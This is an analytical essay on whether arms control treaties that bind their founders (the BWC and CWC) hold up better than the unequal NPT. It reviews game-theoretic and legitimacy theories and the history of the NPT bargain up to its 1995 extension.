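# Do arms agreements that bind their founders' own militaries hold up better?

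## The three treaties and what it means for one to hold up

In arms control treaties, states agree to limit their weapons or give them up. Some treaties bind every party to the same rule, including the states that wrote it, while others let a few states keep what the rest renounce. It seems natural to expect the first kind to last longer and be better obeyed, because the states that wrote it have bound their own armed forces too. Whether the record supports this matters for old treaties and new ones, including any future agreement on advanced artificial intelligence. The drafters of such an agreement would have to decide whether it covers armed forces.

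Most of the evidence comes from three treaties on weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 divides its parties into two classes. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the text published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Five states meet that definition: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other party promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. As Jean Pascal Zanders points out in *NPT Article VI and BTWC Article IX*, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 each outlaw a whole category of weapon and make no exception for any state.

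| Treaty | Core obligation | Opened / in force | Parties | Inspecting body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | The five recognised states must not pass nuclear weapons on; all other parties must not make or acquire them | 1968 / 1970 | 191, counting North Korea | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) |
| BWC | No party may develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological weapons | 1972 / 1975 | 189 | None |
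| CWC | No party may develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and each must destroy any it has | 1993 / 1997 | 193 | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |

The membership figures come from UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* for the NPT, UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* for the BWC and the Arms Control Association for the CWC. The NPT figure depends on whether North Korea is counted. North Korea ratified the treaty and later announced that it was leaving, and governments still dispute its status. Reaching Critical Will's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* leaves it out of the count. Iran could also leave. Its members of parliament were debating an exit in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

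Nearly every state belongs to each of the three treaties, but the few absentees are not a random sample. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the CWC.

### Equal in what respect?

A symmetric treaty applies its ban or limit to every party, including the states that drafted it. An asymmetric treaty lets named or defined parties keep what the others must give up. The BWC and the CWC are symmetric, and the NPT is asymmetric. When the chairman of the CWC's drafting committee presented the text in 1992, he explained that states could accept a total ban because its obligations "were absolutely non-discriminatory". James Crawford, then a judge at the International Court of Justice, quotes the remark in *International Law and the Problem of Change* (2018), a comparison of chemical and nuclear weapons law.

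The definition depends only on the ban. A treaty can also treat its parties unequally in whom it inspects and who governs it, whether or not the ban applies to them equally.

The NPT and the CWC impose different inspection duties. Article III of the NPT requires only the non-nuclear parties to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligation under the treaty. The CWC requires every party to declare its chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and to admit inspectors. Any party may also request a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a site that another party has not declared. According to OPCW's *Executive Council*, only a three-quarters majority of the organisation's 41-member council, or 31 votes, can stop one, so no government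 can block an inspection alone.

The BWC treats its parties equally in a weaker sense, since it has no inspectors to send to any of them. Parties that suspect a violation may consult one another or ask the United Nations Security Council to investigate. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that compliance and verification were still on the agenda of a working group that met in August 2026, more than fifty years after the treaty came into force.

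An amendment to the NPT needs the votes of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Each of the five can therefore veto any change to the clause that favours it.

The CWC has no such lock. *Article VIII* gives each party one vote in the annual conference, which elects the Executive Council for two-year terms. The council has no permanent seats and no veto, and it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. By an understanding written into the article, 16 of the 41 seats go "as a rule" to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions, but this has not guaranteed a seat to a great power. In November 2026 the parties elected Estonia and Poland to represent Eastern Europe and passed over Russia, whose ambassador complained that states with common military and political interests would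 now hold more than a third of the council, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *俄常驻代表：禁止化学武器组织执行理事会中超三分之一的席位由拥有共同军事利益的国家占据* (2026).

The BWC is an awkward case because its ban applies equally to all members, but its procedure for dealing with violations is very unequal. A formal complaint goes to the Security Council, where the five permanent members each hold a veto. These are the same five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers.

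### Founders and great powers

A founder is a state that led the drafting of a treaty. Founders and great powers only partly overlap, even though the best-known treaties came out of talks between Washington and Moscow.

*WMD Compliance and Enforcement in a Changing Global Context* (Wunderlich, Müller and Jakob, 2021), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, defines great powers by their economic and military weight, technology, territory, population, place in bodies such as the Security Council, and willingness to use all this to influence events far from home. It ranks the United States and China at the top, with Russia some way behind, and lists Britain and France among the powers in decline. The NPT's privileged group of nuclear-weapon states, fixed by a date in the 1960s, therefore no longer matches the list of great powers. It never quite matched the list of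 founders either. The treaty names the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom as its depositaries, the governments that keep the official documents, and it could not take effect until all three had ratified it. France and China received the same nuclear status because they had tested nuclear weapons, but the treaty did not include all five states until 1992.

The CWC's founders were also the great powers, and they gave up weapons they owned. The United States and the Soviet Union supported a chemical ban from the late 1960s, when both had chemical weapons. In 1990 they made a bilateral agreement to destroy most of their stocks and press for a global treaty.

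The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted in 2017, is the opposite case. As Crawford recounts, 122 states voted for the text, and none of the nine states that possess nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations. On paper the treaty is as symmetric as the CWC, but its founders agreed to go without a weapon they did not have. This seriously limits what such a treaty can prove about whether founders' self-restraint makes others more willing to comply. The cases that count most for that claim are those in which the founders had something to lose.

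### Four ways to hold up

"Holding up" covers four outcomes, and a treaty may do well on one and badly on another:

- parties stay in;
- parties comply;
- the weapon stays unused, or does not spread;
- parties still accept the rules as fair.

Withdrawal means leaving a treaty lawfully under its exit clause, and defection means breaking it, secretly or openly, while still a party. All three treaties let a party withdraw on nearly identical grounds, if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT requires three months' notice and the CWC 90 days. Because the exit clauses are so similar, their wording is unlikely to explain a difference in how many parties leave.

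The last outcome is legitimacy, the parties' belief that the rules deserve to be obeyed, regardless of fear or reward. It is the hardest to observe because governments have reasons to overstate both their loyalty to a treaty and their grievances against it, while membership is on record and the use of a weapon leaves victims.

Syria shows that a state can violate a treaty and still remain a party to it. It joined the CWC in 2013, and the government of Bashar al-Assad then used chemical weapons in the country's civil war. Syria remained a party throughout. *Article VIII* forbids the OPCW to deprive a state of membership, so the other parties suspended Syria's voting rights instead. They restored those rights in July 2026, after Assad's fall, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Survivors of the attacks took part in OPCW meetings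 that November, according to Ahmad's *Survivors of deposed regime's chemical attacks participate in OPCW meetings* (2026), in which Syria's state news agency attributed the attacks to the former government.

The Syrian case counts as a success for the CWC on membership but a plain failure on compliance and use. Legitimacy is more complicated, because the violations did not lead other governments to question the rule itself. Writing in 2018 with the Syrian attacks in mind, Crawford found no state that defended using or possessing chemical weapons, even as a deterrent.

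The NPT has roughly the reverse profile. A memo from PONARS Eurasia, an academic network, calls it "explicitly discriminatory" and yet one of the most successful treaties of all time, judged by how many states have joined and how few have left or violated it. Wunderlich and colleagues find that its weakness is having a procedure for enforcing the promise not to acquire nuclear weapons but none for enforcing the promise to negotiate their abolition, and that the resulting resentment has at times reduced support for enforcement. Whether the NPT "works" therefore depends on which outcome is being judged.

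### Why three cases cannot settle the question

Even if the two symmetric treaties had a better record than the NPT on all four outcomes, that would not show that symmetry was the reason. The treaties also differ in how useful the weapon is, how easily others can detect cheating, and who acts when someone cheats. With three cases and at least four possible causes, no pair of treaties isolates the effect of symmetry. The BWC and the CWC are both symmetric but differ in inspection. The NPT and the CWC both have inspectors, but they differ in both symmetry and the military value of what they prohibit.

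Military usefulness is perhaps the most damaging rival explanation. On this view, great powers accept an equal ban, and keep to it, because they no longer much want the weapon. The equal terms would then be a result of their low interest in the weapon, not the reason the ban holds up. A good deal of evidence supports this. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) reports a general view that chemical weapons have little military utility. By contrast, the United States, Britain and France responded to the 2017 nuclear ban by declaring that nuclear deterrence had been "essential to keeping the peace" for over 70 years.

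But the explanation is not fully convincing, because governments evidently saw some value in these weapons while they were negotiating to abolish them. Washington and Moscow were building up their chemical arsenals between 1975 and 1993, as Zanders notes, and Iraq used gas in its war with Iran in the 1980s. A better test would be an equal ban on a weapon that the ban's founders still considered valuable, or an equal ban that survived after the weapon became more attractive.

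The treaties also differ in how easily cheating can be detected. A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, difficult to make, and can be accounted for by weight. Chemical weapons have no comparable marker. The CWC defines a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted purposes, such as industry or protection, and holds it in suitable types and quantities, so identifying the chemical may not be enough to show a violation. Biological weapons are even harder to detect, since a laboratory can grow a large stock from a small sample with equipment that also makes vaccines. The symmetric treaties may therefore suffer more hidden cheating than the NPT for reasons unrelated to fairness.

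Zanders is more optimistic about biological weapons. He argues that others would notice a state preparing to use them, because it would have to test them in the field, train troops and write doctrine. The Soviet Union concealed a large programme after joining the BWC, which is hard to reconcile with this argument. If detectability is what matters, the CWC and the BWC are the treaties to compare, because their bans are equally strict but only the CWC has inspectors.

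That leaves enforcement, meaning who responds to a violation and how. Under the NPT, the IAEA's board can report a state to the Security Council, which may do nothing, seek clarification or impose mandatory measures, all subject to the veto. Some of the most useful pressure comes from outside the treaty. After India's 1974 nuclear test, for instance, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of sensitive technology. The CWC's council can demand that a party correct a violation within a set time, and in grave cases it also brings the matter to the Security Council. The BWC offers little beyond referral to the Security Council.

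Wunderlich and colleagues compare the three treaties and conclude that success depends on whether the members are united and the great powers committed, not on a measure's type or structure. If they are right, whether a ban applies equally to all members is secondary, and the NPT can outperform a fairer treaty whenever the major powers agree to defend it.

Their own evidence suggests a complication, however. If unequal obligations make the non-nuclear parties less willing to support enforcement, then symmetry may work by strengthening enforcement, not separately from it. Comparing cases within a single treaty can help separate the two. When the great powers agree about one violator and split over another, the ban's terms are the same in both cases, so those terms can't explain the difference in outcome.

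## What theory predicts about equal and unequal obligations

Scholars of arms agreements disagree about whether equal terms matter. One reason to think they do comes from game theory, in which two rivals can hold each other to a shared limit by threatening to drop it. If one of them is exempt, that threat loses its force and something else has to replace it. Much of the theoretical dispute is about what replaces it, who supplies the replacement, and whether states that feel unfairly treated eventually stop responding to it.

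### Restraint between equals

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both end up worse off if both cheat. In the arms version, each state chooses between complying with a limit and arming. A state's payoff depends on both choices:

- T (temptation) is what a state gets by arming while its rival complies;
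- R (reward) is what each gets when both comply;
- P (punishment) is what each gets when both arm;
- S (the sucker's payoff) is what a state gets by complying while its rival arms.

T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. If the two states met only once, both would arm. They may not if they face the same choice year after year, because each can then make its own restraint depend on the other's. One way to do this is to comply as long as the other state does and arm for good once it cheats. Game theorists call this the "grim strategy", and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe it as the most extreme punishment available in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*.

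Whether the threat works depends on how much the states care about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures this on a scale from 0 to 1, and a payoff next year is worth δ times the same payoff today. A state that always complies gets R every year, which adds up to R/(1−δ). A state that cheats gets T once and P in every later year, or T + δP/(1−δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating when

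δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold discount factor is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 complies, because it gets 30 from complying and 14 from cheating. With a discount factor of 0.3, it arms, because cheating yields about 5.4 and complying only about 4.3.

The calculation assumes that the rival notices cheating within a year. If the rival needs two years, the cheater collects T twice and the threshold rises to about 0.71. If the rival needs four years, the threshold is about 0.84. Slow detection can therefore ruin even an equal agreement that both sides would like to keep.

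Where the condition holds, equal restraint can last, but two states that each expect the other to arm will also keep arming indefinitely, since neither gains by stopping alone. Reaching an agreement is a separate difficulty. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models a round of bargaining before the repeated game and finds that a longer future makes a deal easier to enforce but gives states a reason to bargain harder over its terms, since they will live with them for longer. James Morrow's data on the laws of war offer evidence on whether governments answer violations in kind.

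### What an exemption does to the calculation

Now exempt one of the two states, and suppose that it arms whatever the other does. The bound state can no longer reach T or R. It gets S if it complies and P if it arms, and since P is higher, it arms unless someone changes the payoffs. Let b stand for the side benefits of complying, such as help with civil reactors or a promise of military protection, and c for the punishment it expects if it arms. It complies only if

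b + c ≥ P − S.

With the same numbers as before, P − S is 1. If the side benefits are worth 0.4, the expected punishment must be at least 0.6.

In this simplified illustration, the discount factor drops out once one power is exempt. A bound state that cares a great deal about the future has no more reason to comply than one that cares little, because its restraint today does not bring any restraint from the exempt power tomorrow. Threatening to arm in return is also useless against a state that is already arming. Enforcement therefore has to replace reciprocity, and compliance lasts only as long as somebody keeps supplying the benefits and threats.

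Three features of real treaties weaken this conclusion. The first is that the gap between P and S may be small. A minor state that built a few weapons might be hardly safer from a superpower than before, and an ally of the exempt power may not fear that power's weapons at all. Such states give up little by joining an unequal treaty.

Most states also worry more about their neighbours than about a distant great power, and the neighbours are usually bound too. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, for example, told the United States in 1963 that his country could build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but had no wish to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. The NPT works much like an equal treaty between Sweden and West Germany. It contains many equal bargains between non-nuclear rivals, all within one unequal bargain with the five recognised powers.

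Finally, the exempt power may promise to reduce its own arsenal if the others hold back. Its conduct then depends on theirs, which restores some reciprocity. Article VI of the NPT contains a promise of this sort, to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The theories that follow probably differ most sharply on how much that promise matters.

### Buying and compelling restraint

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the NPT as a deal between a cartel of nuclear powers and all other states. The other states come in pairs of local rivals, and each pair faces its own prisoner's dilemma. To secure their restraint, the cartel offers a reward for joining the treaty and threatens one sanction for staying out and another for joining and then cheating.

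In Verdier's model, a state joins the cartel only if the payment for joining plus the sanction for staying out at least equals the intensity of its local rivalry minus the cost of building the weapon. This condition has the same form as the inequality for a bound state, except that the armed rival is a neighbour rather than an exempt power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rivalry is worth 8 and the weapon costs 3. The payment and the sanction must then total at least 5, so if the cartel can threaten outsiders with a sanction worth 2, it must also pay at least 3.

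Joining does not guarantee compliance, because inspectors miss some cheating. Under Verdier's formula, the sanction for a cheat who is caught must be at least 7 if inspectors miss half of the cheating, and at least 22 if they miss four-fifths. The formula also implies that the harder the cartel punishes outsiders, the harder it must punish cheats. His explanation is that pressure on outsiders brings in states that find compliance burdensome, and these members are the most tempted to cheat.

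The cartel could negotiate with every country separately and pay each one exactly what it needs. That would take enormous effort. It could instead offer one treaty to all, which saves effort but overpays the countries that would have settled for less. Verdier shows that the cheapest policy combines the two and sorts states by how costly they find compliance:

- Low-cost states, such as Mexico and Senegal, join on the treaty's terms alone.
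- Intermediate states need something extra. When South Korea arranged to buy a French plant for separating plutonium, the United States threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor, and promised to keep its troops in the country.
- High-cost states are too expensive to win over. The cartel leaves them out and sanctions them. India, Israel and Pakistan fall into this group.

The result is more unequal than the text of the NPT suggests, since even the non-nuclear parties do not all get the same deal. Verdier sees this as a strength, because uniform treatment would waste resources on states that needed no persuading.

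His model makes the strong assumptions that all states know one another's costs, that the cartel's promises and threats are believable, and that the nuclear powers act as a single player. He also leaves out the disarmament promise, although he acknowledges that the superpowers' failure to keep it has been a sticking point at every review conference.

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) treat the nuclear powers as separate actors. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, they ask why the United States and the Soviet Union, rivals in almost everything else, worked together to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Their answer combines two older accounts of the NPT. In the "grand bargain" account, most states gave up nuclear weapons willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers and received something in return. In the "cartel" account,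 the strong imposed restraint on the weak. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither the bargain nor coercion could have worked alone. Some states would have armed whatever the bargain offered, so the superpowers had to coerce them. But coercion takes so many resources that the superpowers could manage it only because there were few such states.

The superpowers also had to act together. In a review of Coe and Vaynman's paper, Julia Macdonald explains that collusion let each superpower share the burden of enforcement and avoid exploitation by the other (Maddux and Macdonald 2017, *Article Review Forum 68*). If Washington had restrained its allies while Moscow armed its own, Washington would have been worse off. Coe and Vaynman trace the change of attitude to both superpowers' early experience with nuclear-armed allies, which proved harder to manage.

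On this account, the unequal treaty still involves reciprocity, but the superpowers exchanged restraint with each other, not with the states they bound. Each policed its own side as long as the other did the same. If that is right, the NPT depends on an equal bargain between two exempt powers, and the condition on the discount factor applies to them.

Macdonald points out that Coe and Vaynman built their theory for a world with two superpowers. It leaves open what happens if the United States no longer wants to carry the burden, or if China does not share the Soviet Union's interest in colluding. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian writing in the same forum, doubts the theory's explanation of how collusion began. He thinks France's quarrels with NATO and China's with Moscow mattered less than Soviet worries about West Germany and the superpowers' new ability to destroy each other. His objection is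 more about why the superpowers colluded than about what their collusion achieved, and it does not challenge the claim that enforcement was feasible only because most states did not need it.

Historians have also questioned whether the grand bargain was a real exchange. In their introduction to *Forum, No. 8*, a forum on new archival work, Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015) note that it is unclear whether either superpower took its promises on disarmament and civil technology very seriously. Eliza Gheorghe's review cites research by Dane Swango, who found that the United States conceded little by promising civil nuclear help in the treaty, because it kept deciding such cases as it had before. This matters for the value of b because a benefit that a state would receive anyway gives it no reason to comply.

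### Why inspection can be harder to accept than the ban

The argument so far assumes that someone can observe who is arming. A later paper, *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), makes observation the main problem. They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare, because a state can always prove its good faith by letting inspectors in. But inspectors see other things too, and a visit to check that a base holds no forbidden weapons may also show how to attack it.

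Their model has one state that might arm and another that monitors it. The state that might arm chooses whether to open itself to inspection, and a workable deal has to meet two requirements:

- The transparency requirement sets a minimum level of openness. The chance of catching a cheat, multiplied by what the cheat would lose if the deal ended, must outweigh the expected gain from arming in secret.
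- The security requirement sets a maximum. Inspection must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would do better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

A deal that relies on inspectors is possible only if the minimum level of openness is no higher than the maximum. When inspection reveals nothing of military use, there is no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states can always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. When inspection reveals a lot, no level of openness satisfies both sides. Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both states can arm and be inspected.

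The severity of the trade-off depends on the weapon. Inspectors can monitor large, slow and distinctive activities with little intrusion. For example, they can monitor the production of plutonium or enriched uranium at a few big plants, whereas checking a ban on turning that material into bombs might require visits to many military bases. Weapons that resemble civilian goods are even harder to monitor, which Coe and Vaynman illustrate by contrasting cyber weapons with warships. The trade-off also depends on the state. A closed government whose army runs the relevant sites and keeps the regime in power has more to hide than an open one whose sites belong to private firms.

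Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use the access to organise its overthrow. The obstruction helped convince Washington that the programmes still existed. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed weaknesses in its forces, while France would not accept limits on armies without inspections. The great powers did limit large warships, which they could count through ordinary espionage.

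Coe and Vaynman did not set out to compare equal and unequal treaties, but their argument implies a problem for equal ones. Inspections under an equal treaty expose its founders too, and powerful founders tend to have the most military secrets. An exemption spares them this exposure. One would therefore expect great powers to accept an equal ban when they can monitor one another from a distance, or when inspectors would see little of value. Otherwise they are likely to weaken the inspections or later refuse them.

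Coe and Vaynman note that a total ban on nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden weapons shift the balance of power much more when the other side has none. Extending a ban to its founders therefore makes it fairer, but also means it needs stricter inspection.

### Fairness as a cause of compliance

None of these models accounts for whether states think the rules are fair. Harald Müller, a German political scientist who headed the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, considers this a basic mistake. In a commentary for the Hiroshima Report (2013), which assesses how well different groups of NPT parties keep their commitments, he cites research in fields from child psychology to experimental economics. He says it shows that people who feel unjustly treated become angry and aggressive. He believes the same concerns shape security policy, so rules encourage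 cooperation when states regard them as fair and can destroy it when they don't.

Like Wunderlich and colleagues, Müller thinks that resentment of inequality weakens enforcement, because the parties split when they need to respond together to a violation. He also compares two disputes over access to civil nuclear technology. Western governments settled their quarrel over American export controls by agreeing on common supply rules and stricter safeguards. The same quarrel between Western and non-aligned states almost entirely blocked further strengthening of the system. He attributes the difference to the much wider gap between Western and non-aligned ideas of justice.

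Müller (2008), in *Zwischen Macht und Gerechtigkeit* ("Between Power and Justice"), lists 26 states that considered, began or completed work on nuclear weapons and then gave it up, most of them during the NPT negotiations or afterwards. He argues that security guarantees cannot fully explain this, because 16 of these states were non-aligned or were Soviet successor states without a protecting ally. In his view, the promise of disarmament gave the world a respite. If non-nuclear states conclude that the promise was empty, he expects the NPT to erode slowly but steadily and ultimately fail. *Between Power and Justice*, a related article in English, adds that the treaty has also lost legitimacy because of a belief that supplier countries are ready to withhold nuclear technology from developing ones.

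The timing fits Müller's theory and the collusion theory equally well, since the superpowers began to cooperate against proliferation in the same years. The 16 states without a guarantee do not refute Verdier, who would expect some of them to have joined because compliance required little of them.

In *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that states will tolerate unequal rules that have a principled basis. In the NPT, this basis was the exchange of non-proliferation for eventual disarmament. The trouble began when a treaty meant to lead to a disarmed world started to look like a way of managing a nuclear-armed one. If the only remaining basis is the "naked self-interest of the powerful few", she expects the treaty's legitimacy to collapse.

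She identifies four grievances among the non-nuclear states. Two are that the NPT's enforcement and its inspections are one-sided. Another is that nuclear deterrence, their own or an ally's, protects some countries while the rest must rely on law and morality. The last is that the nuclear powers and their allies have been reinterpreting the right to peaceful technology so that others would give up enriching uranium. At least eighteen countries already enrich it.

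Tannenwald also reports the opposing view of conservative critics of arms control. They argue that governments base decisions about nuclear weapons on security, that India, Iran and North Korea would have pursued nuclear weapons whatever the United States did with its own, and that complaints of unfairness are a cynical excuse. She replies that states with no interest in building a bomb regularly make the same complaints.

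The reply is a good defense of the complaint's sincerity, but it does not show that the complaint changes anyone's decision to build a weapon. The states she has in mind are by definition not building any. Her evidence about inspection is better. At one NPT review conference, the nuclear powers failed to persuade non-aligned states to accept stricter safeguards, which would have applied mostly to countries that already had the heavier obligations. Such resentment makes c smaller for the few states that are tempted to build a weapon.

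The legitimacy argument and the collusion model have more in common here than they seem to. In Coe and Vaynman's model, most states must comply willingly because coercing many of them would be too burdensome for the superpowers. If resentment made a large number of willing states reluctant, the burden of enforcement would grow until the superpowers gave up. The two accounts disagree about whether this has been happening.

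### High compliance with easy promises

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom give a reason to doubt that counting violations can show which agreements hold up better. They were answering the "managerial school", scholars who had found that states mostly obey treaties even without enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may still make few mistakes, because it has switched to easier pieces. Governments likewise tend to sign treaties they can keep.

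Judging a treaty requires knowing its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper treaties create more temptation to cheat and need stronger punishment. In a worked example of a tariff agreement between two states with a discount factor of 0.95, a tariff cut of 5 percent survives if each side can punish cheating for two periods. Even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent.

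The arms treaties they examine mostly fit this pattern. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels when the United States was not building any. The follow-up agreement, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. By contrast, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s required real sacrifices, and they describe it as the arms agreement with the most compliance problems.

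Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and strategic arms do not fit the theory, because they made deep cuts without special provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues suggest that these cuts were shallower than they appear, because the Soviet system that would have built the weapons was disappearing. That may be true, but their theory is difficult to disprove if they can reclassify exceptions in this way. They acknowledge the general problem, which is that nobody can directly observe how much a government wanted to cheat.

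"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" (1996) argues that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation helped it, and that whether the punishment is just makes no difference to whether the treaty survives: "Fairness and justice must take a back seat to the correct disincentive."

Their objection applies to the CWC and the BWC, whose founders may have given up weapons they no longer much wanted, but it also applies to the NPT. Verdier observes that some countries would have given up the nuclear option for much less than the treaty offered, so their decades of compliance are weak evidence about the effect of an exemption.

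### Where the predictions differ

The theories can all explain why most states obey most arms treaties. They part company over when obedience should fail.

| Theory | When a treaty should hold | What would count against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The main rivals accept the same limit, care about the future and detect cheating quickly | Bound states stay disarmed for decades while the exempt power they fear arms freely and nobody pays or threatens them |
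| Threats and bribes (Verdier) | The strong keep paying and threatening the states that find compliance costly | Costly compliance continues after the payments and threats stop |
| Collusion (Coe and Vaynman) | The great powers enforce together and most states need no coercion | Enforcement stays strong after the great powers fall out |
| Transparency and security (Coe and Vaynman) | States can verify the limit without exposing other secrets | Great powers regularly open sensitive military sites to rivals |
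| Legitimacy (Müller, Tannenwald) | Parties see a principled reason for any inequality | Aggrieved states keep supporting inspections and sanctions as firmly as before |
| Shallow commitment (Downs and colleagues) | The treaty asks for little, or punishment is strong | States keep a costly limit for a long time without enforcement |

Only reciprocity and legitimacy give a direct reason to prefer equal terms, and they predict different kinds of failure. If an agreement depends on reciprocity, a violation by one rival should quickly lead the states it threatens to arm, while distant countries should hardly react. If it depends on legitimacy, the agreement should weaken gradually, and the decline should spread to states that face no threat, appearing first in their votes on inspections and sanctions.

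The legitimacy and collusion theories are easiest to tell apart when the great powers cooperate but do not disarm. Müller and Tannenwald would expect support for the NPT to weaken then, while Coe and Vaynman would expect the treaty to hold. The predictions reverse for an equal ban whose great-power members no longer cooperate, because its terms remain fair but joint enforcement breaks down.

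## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: a treaty with two classes of member

The NPT is the obvious place to look for damage from unequal terms, because it has divided its members into two classes for more than fifty years. In that time several states have refused to join, cheated or left, and the last three review conferences have ended without agreement. Governments complained about inequality in many of these cases, but nearly all of them also had a more pressing reason for what they did, usually a feared rival or a war.

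### What each side promised

In the treaty text published by UNODA, Article I bars the five nuclear-weapon states from passing on nuclear weapons or helping a non-nuclear state to make its own. Article II bars non-nuclear states from acquiring nuclear weapons or seeking such help. Neither article limits how many weapons the five may build for themselves.

Article III adds safeguards on all the nuclear material in a non-nuclear party's peaceful activities. It also allows exporters to supply a non-nuclear state with nuclear material, or the special equipment for making it, only if the material comes under safeguards.

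Two articles offer something in return. Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and requires all parties to share equipment and knowledge as fully as possible. The right applies only "in conformity with Articles I and II", but this limit is hard to enforce because a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs.

Article VI requires every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the nuclear arms race at an early date and on nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline and does not require the negotiations to succeed. Pretorius and Sauer (2022) explain in *When is it legitimate to abandon the NPT?* that the nuclear powers can therefore argue that they promised only to negotiate, while most other parties believe the nuclear powers promised to disarm.

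Article IX limits the privileged class to states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India first tested in 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons, unless the parties amended the treaty.

Article X requires a departing state to explain to the other parties and the Security Council which extraordinary events led it to leave. It also gave the treaty an initial 25-year term, after which a majority of the parties would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Pretorius and Sauer argue that the two provisions together gave non-nuclear states a way to press the nuclear powers on disarmament.

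### Why states without the bomb accepted

Ireland warned the United Nations in 1958 that more nuclear powers would make peace harder to keep and disarmament harder to negotiate. Many governments, including Sweden's, were also thinking of their neighbours. For that reason, lecture slides from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) describe safeguards as a bargain. The slides add that inspections of civilian plants could serve as a trial for later checks on the superpowers' own disarmament.

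According to *Into the bargain*, a history of the negotiations, the treaty required Washington and Moscow to cooperate, but they also needed international consent, which let non-nuclear states write some of their own preferences into the text. Article IV was one result. Pretorius and Sauer report that its supporters feared losing access to technology and thought that inspectors might spy on their industries. Even with these concessions, about a quarter of the UN's members voted against the treaty or abstained in 1968.

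France was among the critics, complaining in a diplomatic note that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries" over non-nuclear nations (quoted in Dombey, *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*). Yet France already had the bomb and would have belonged to the privileged class, which suggests that a government's complaints about inequality don't reliably show its motives.

In 2000 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, said that under the treaty's fundamental bargain, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and in exchange the states that had them committed "to eventually give them up" (Carnegie Endowment, 2000). On this view the inequality was tolerable because it was temporary. The Carnegie Endowment also cites Colombia's argument that only total elimination would protect non-nuclear states from nuclear threats.

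### The extension of 1995

In 1995, the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty. As Kimball and Rydell (2020) recount in *The NPT in 1995*, many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, feared that a permanent treaty would let the nuclear powers keep their arsenals forever. Indonesia and South Africa proposed a compromise in which the treaty would become permanent and, in return, the parties would strengthen the review process and adopt a list of disarmament goals. The list included a treaty by 1996 banning nuclear tests, talks on banning the production of material for bombs, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals. A separate resolution endorsed a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, a long-standing Arab demand.

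The conference declared, without a vote, that a majority supported the extension. This spared opponents from having to vote against it. The extension was the only legally binding part of the package.

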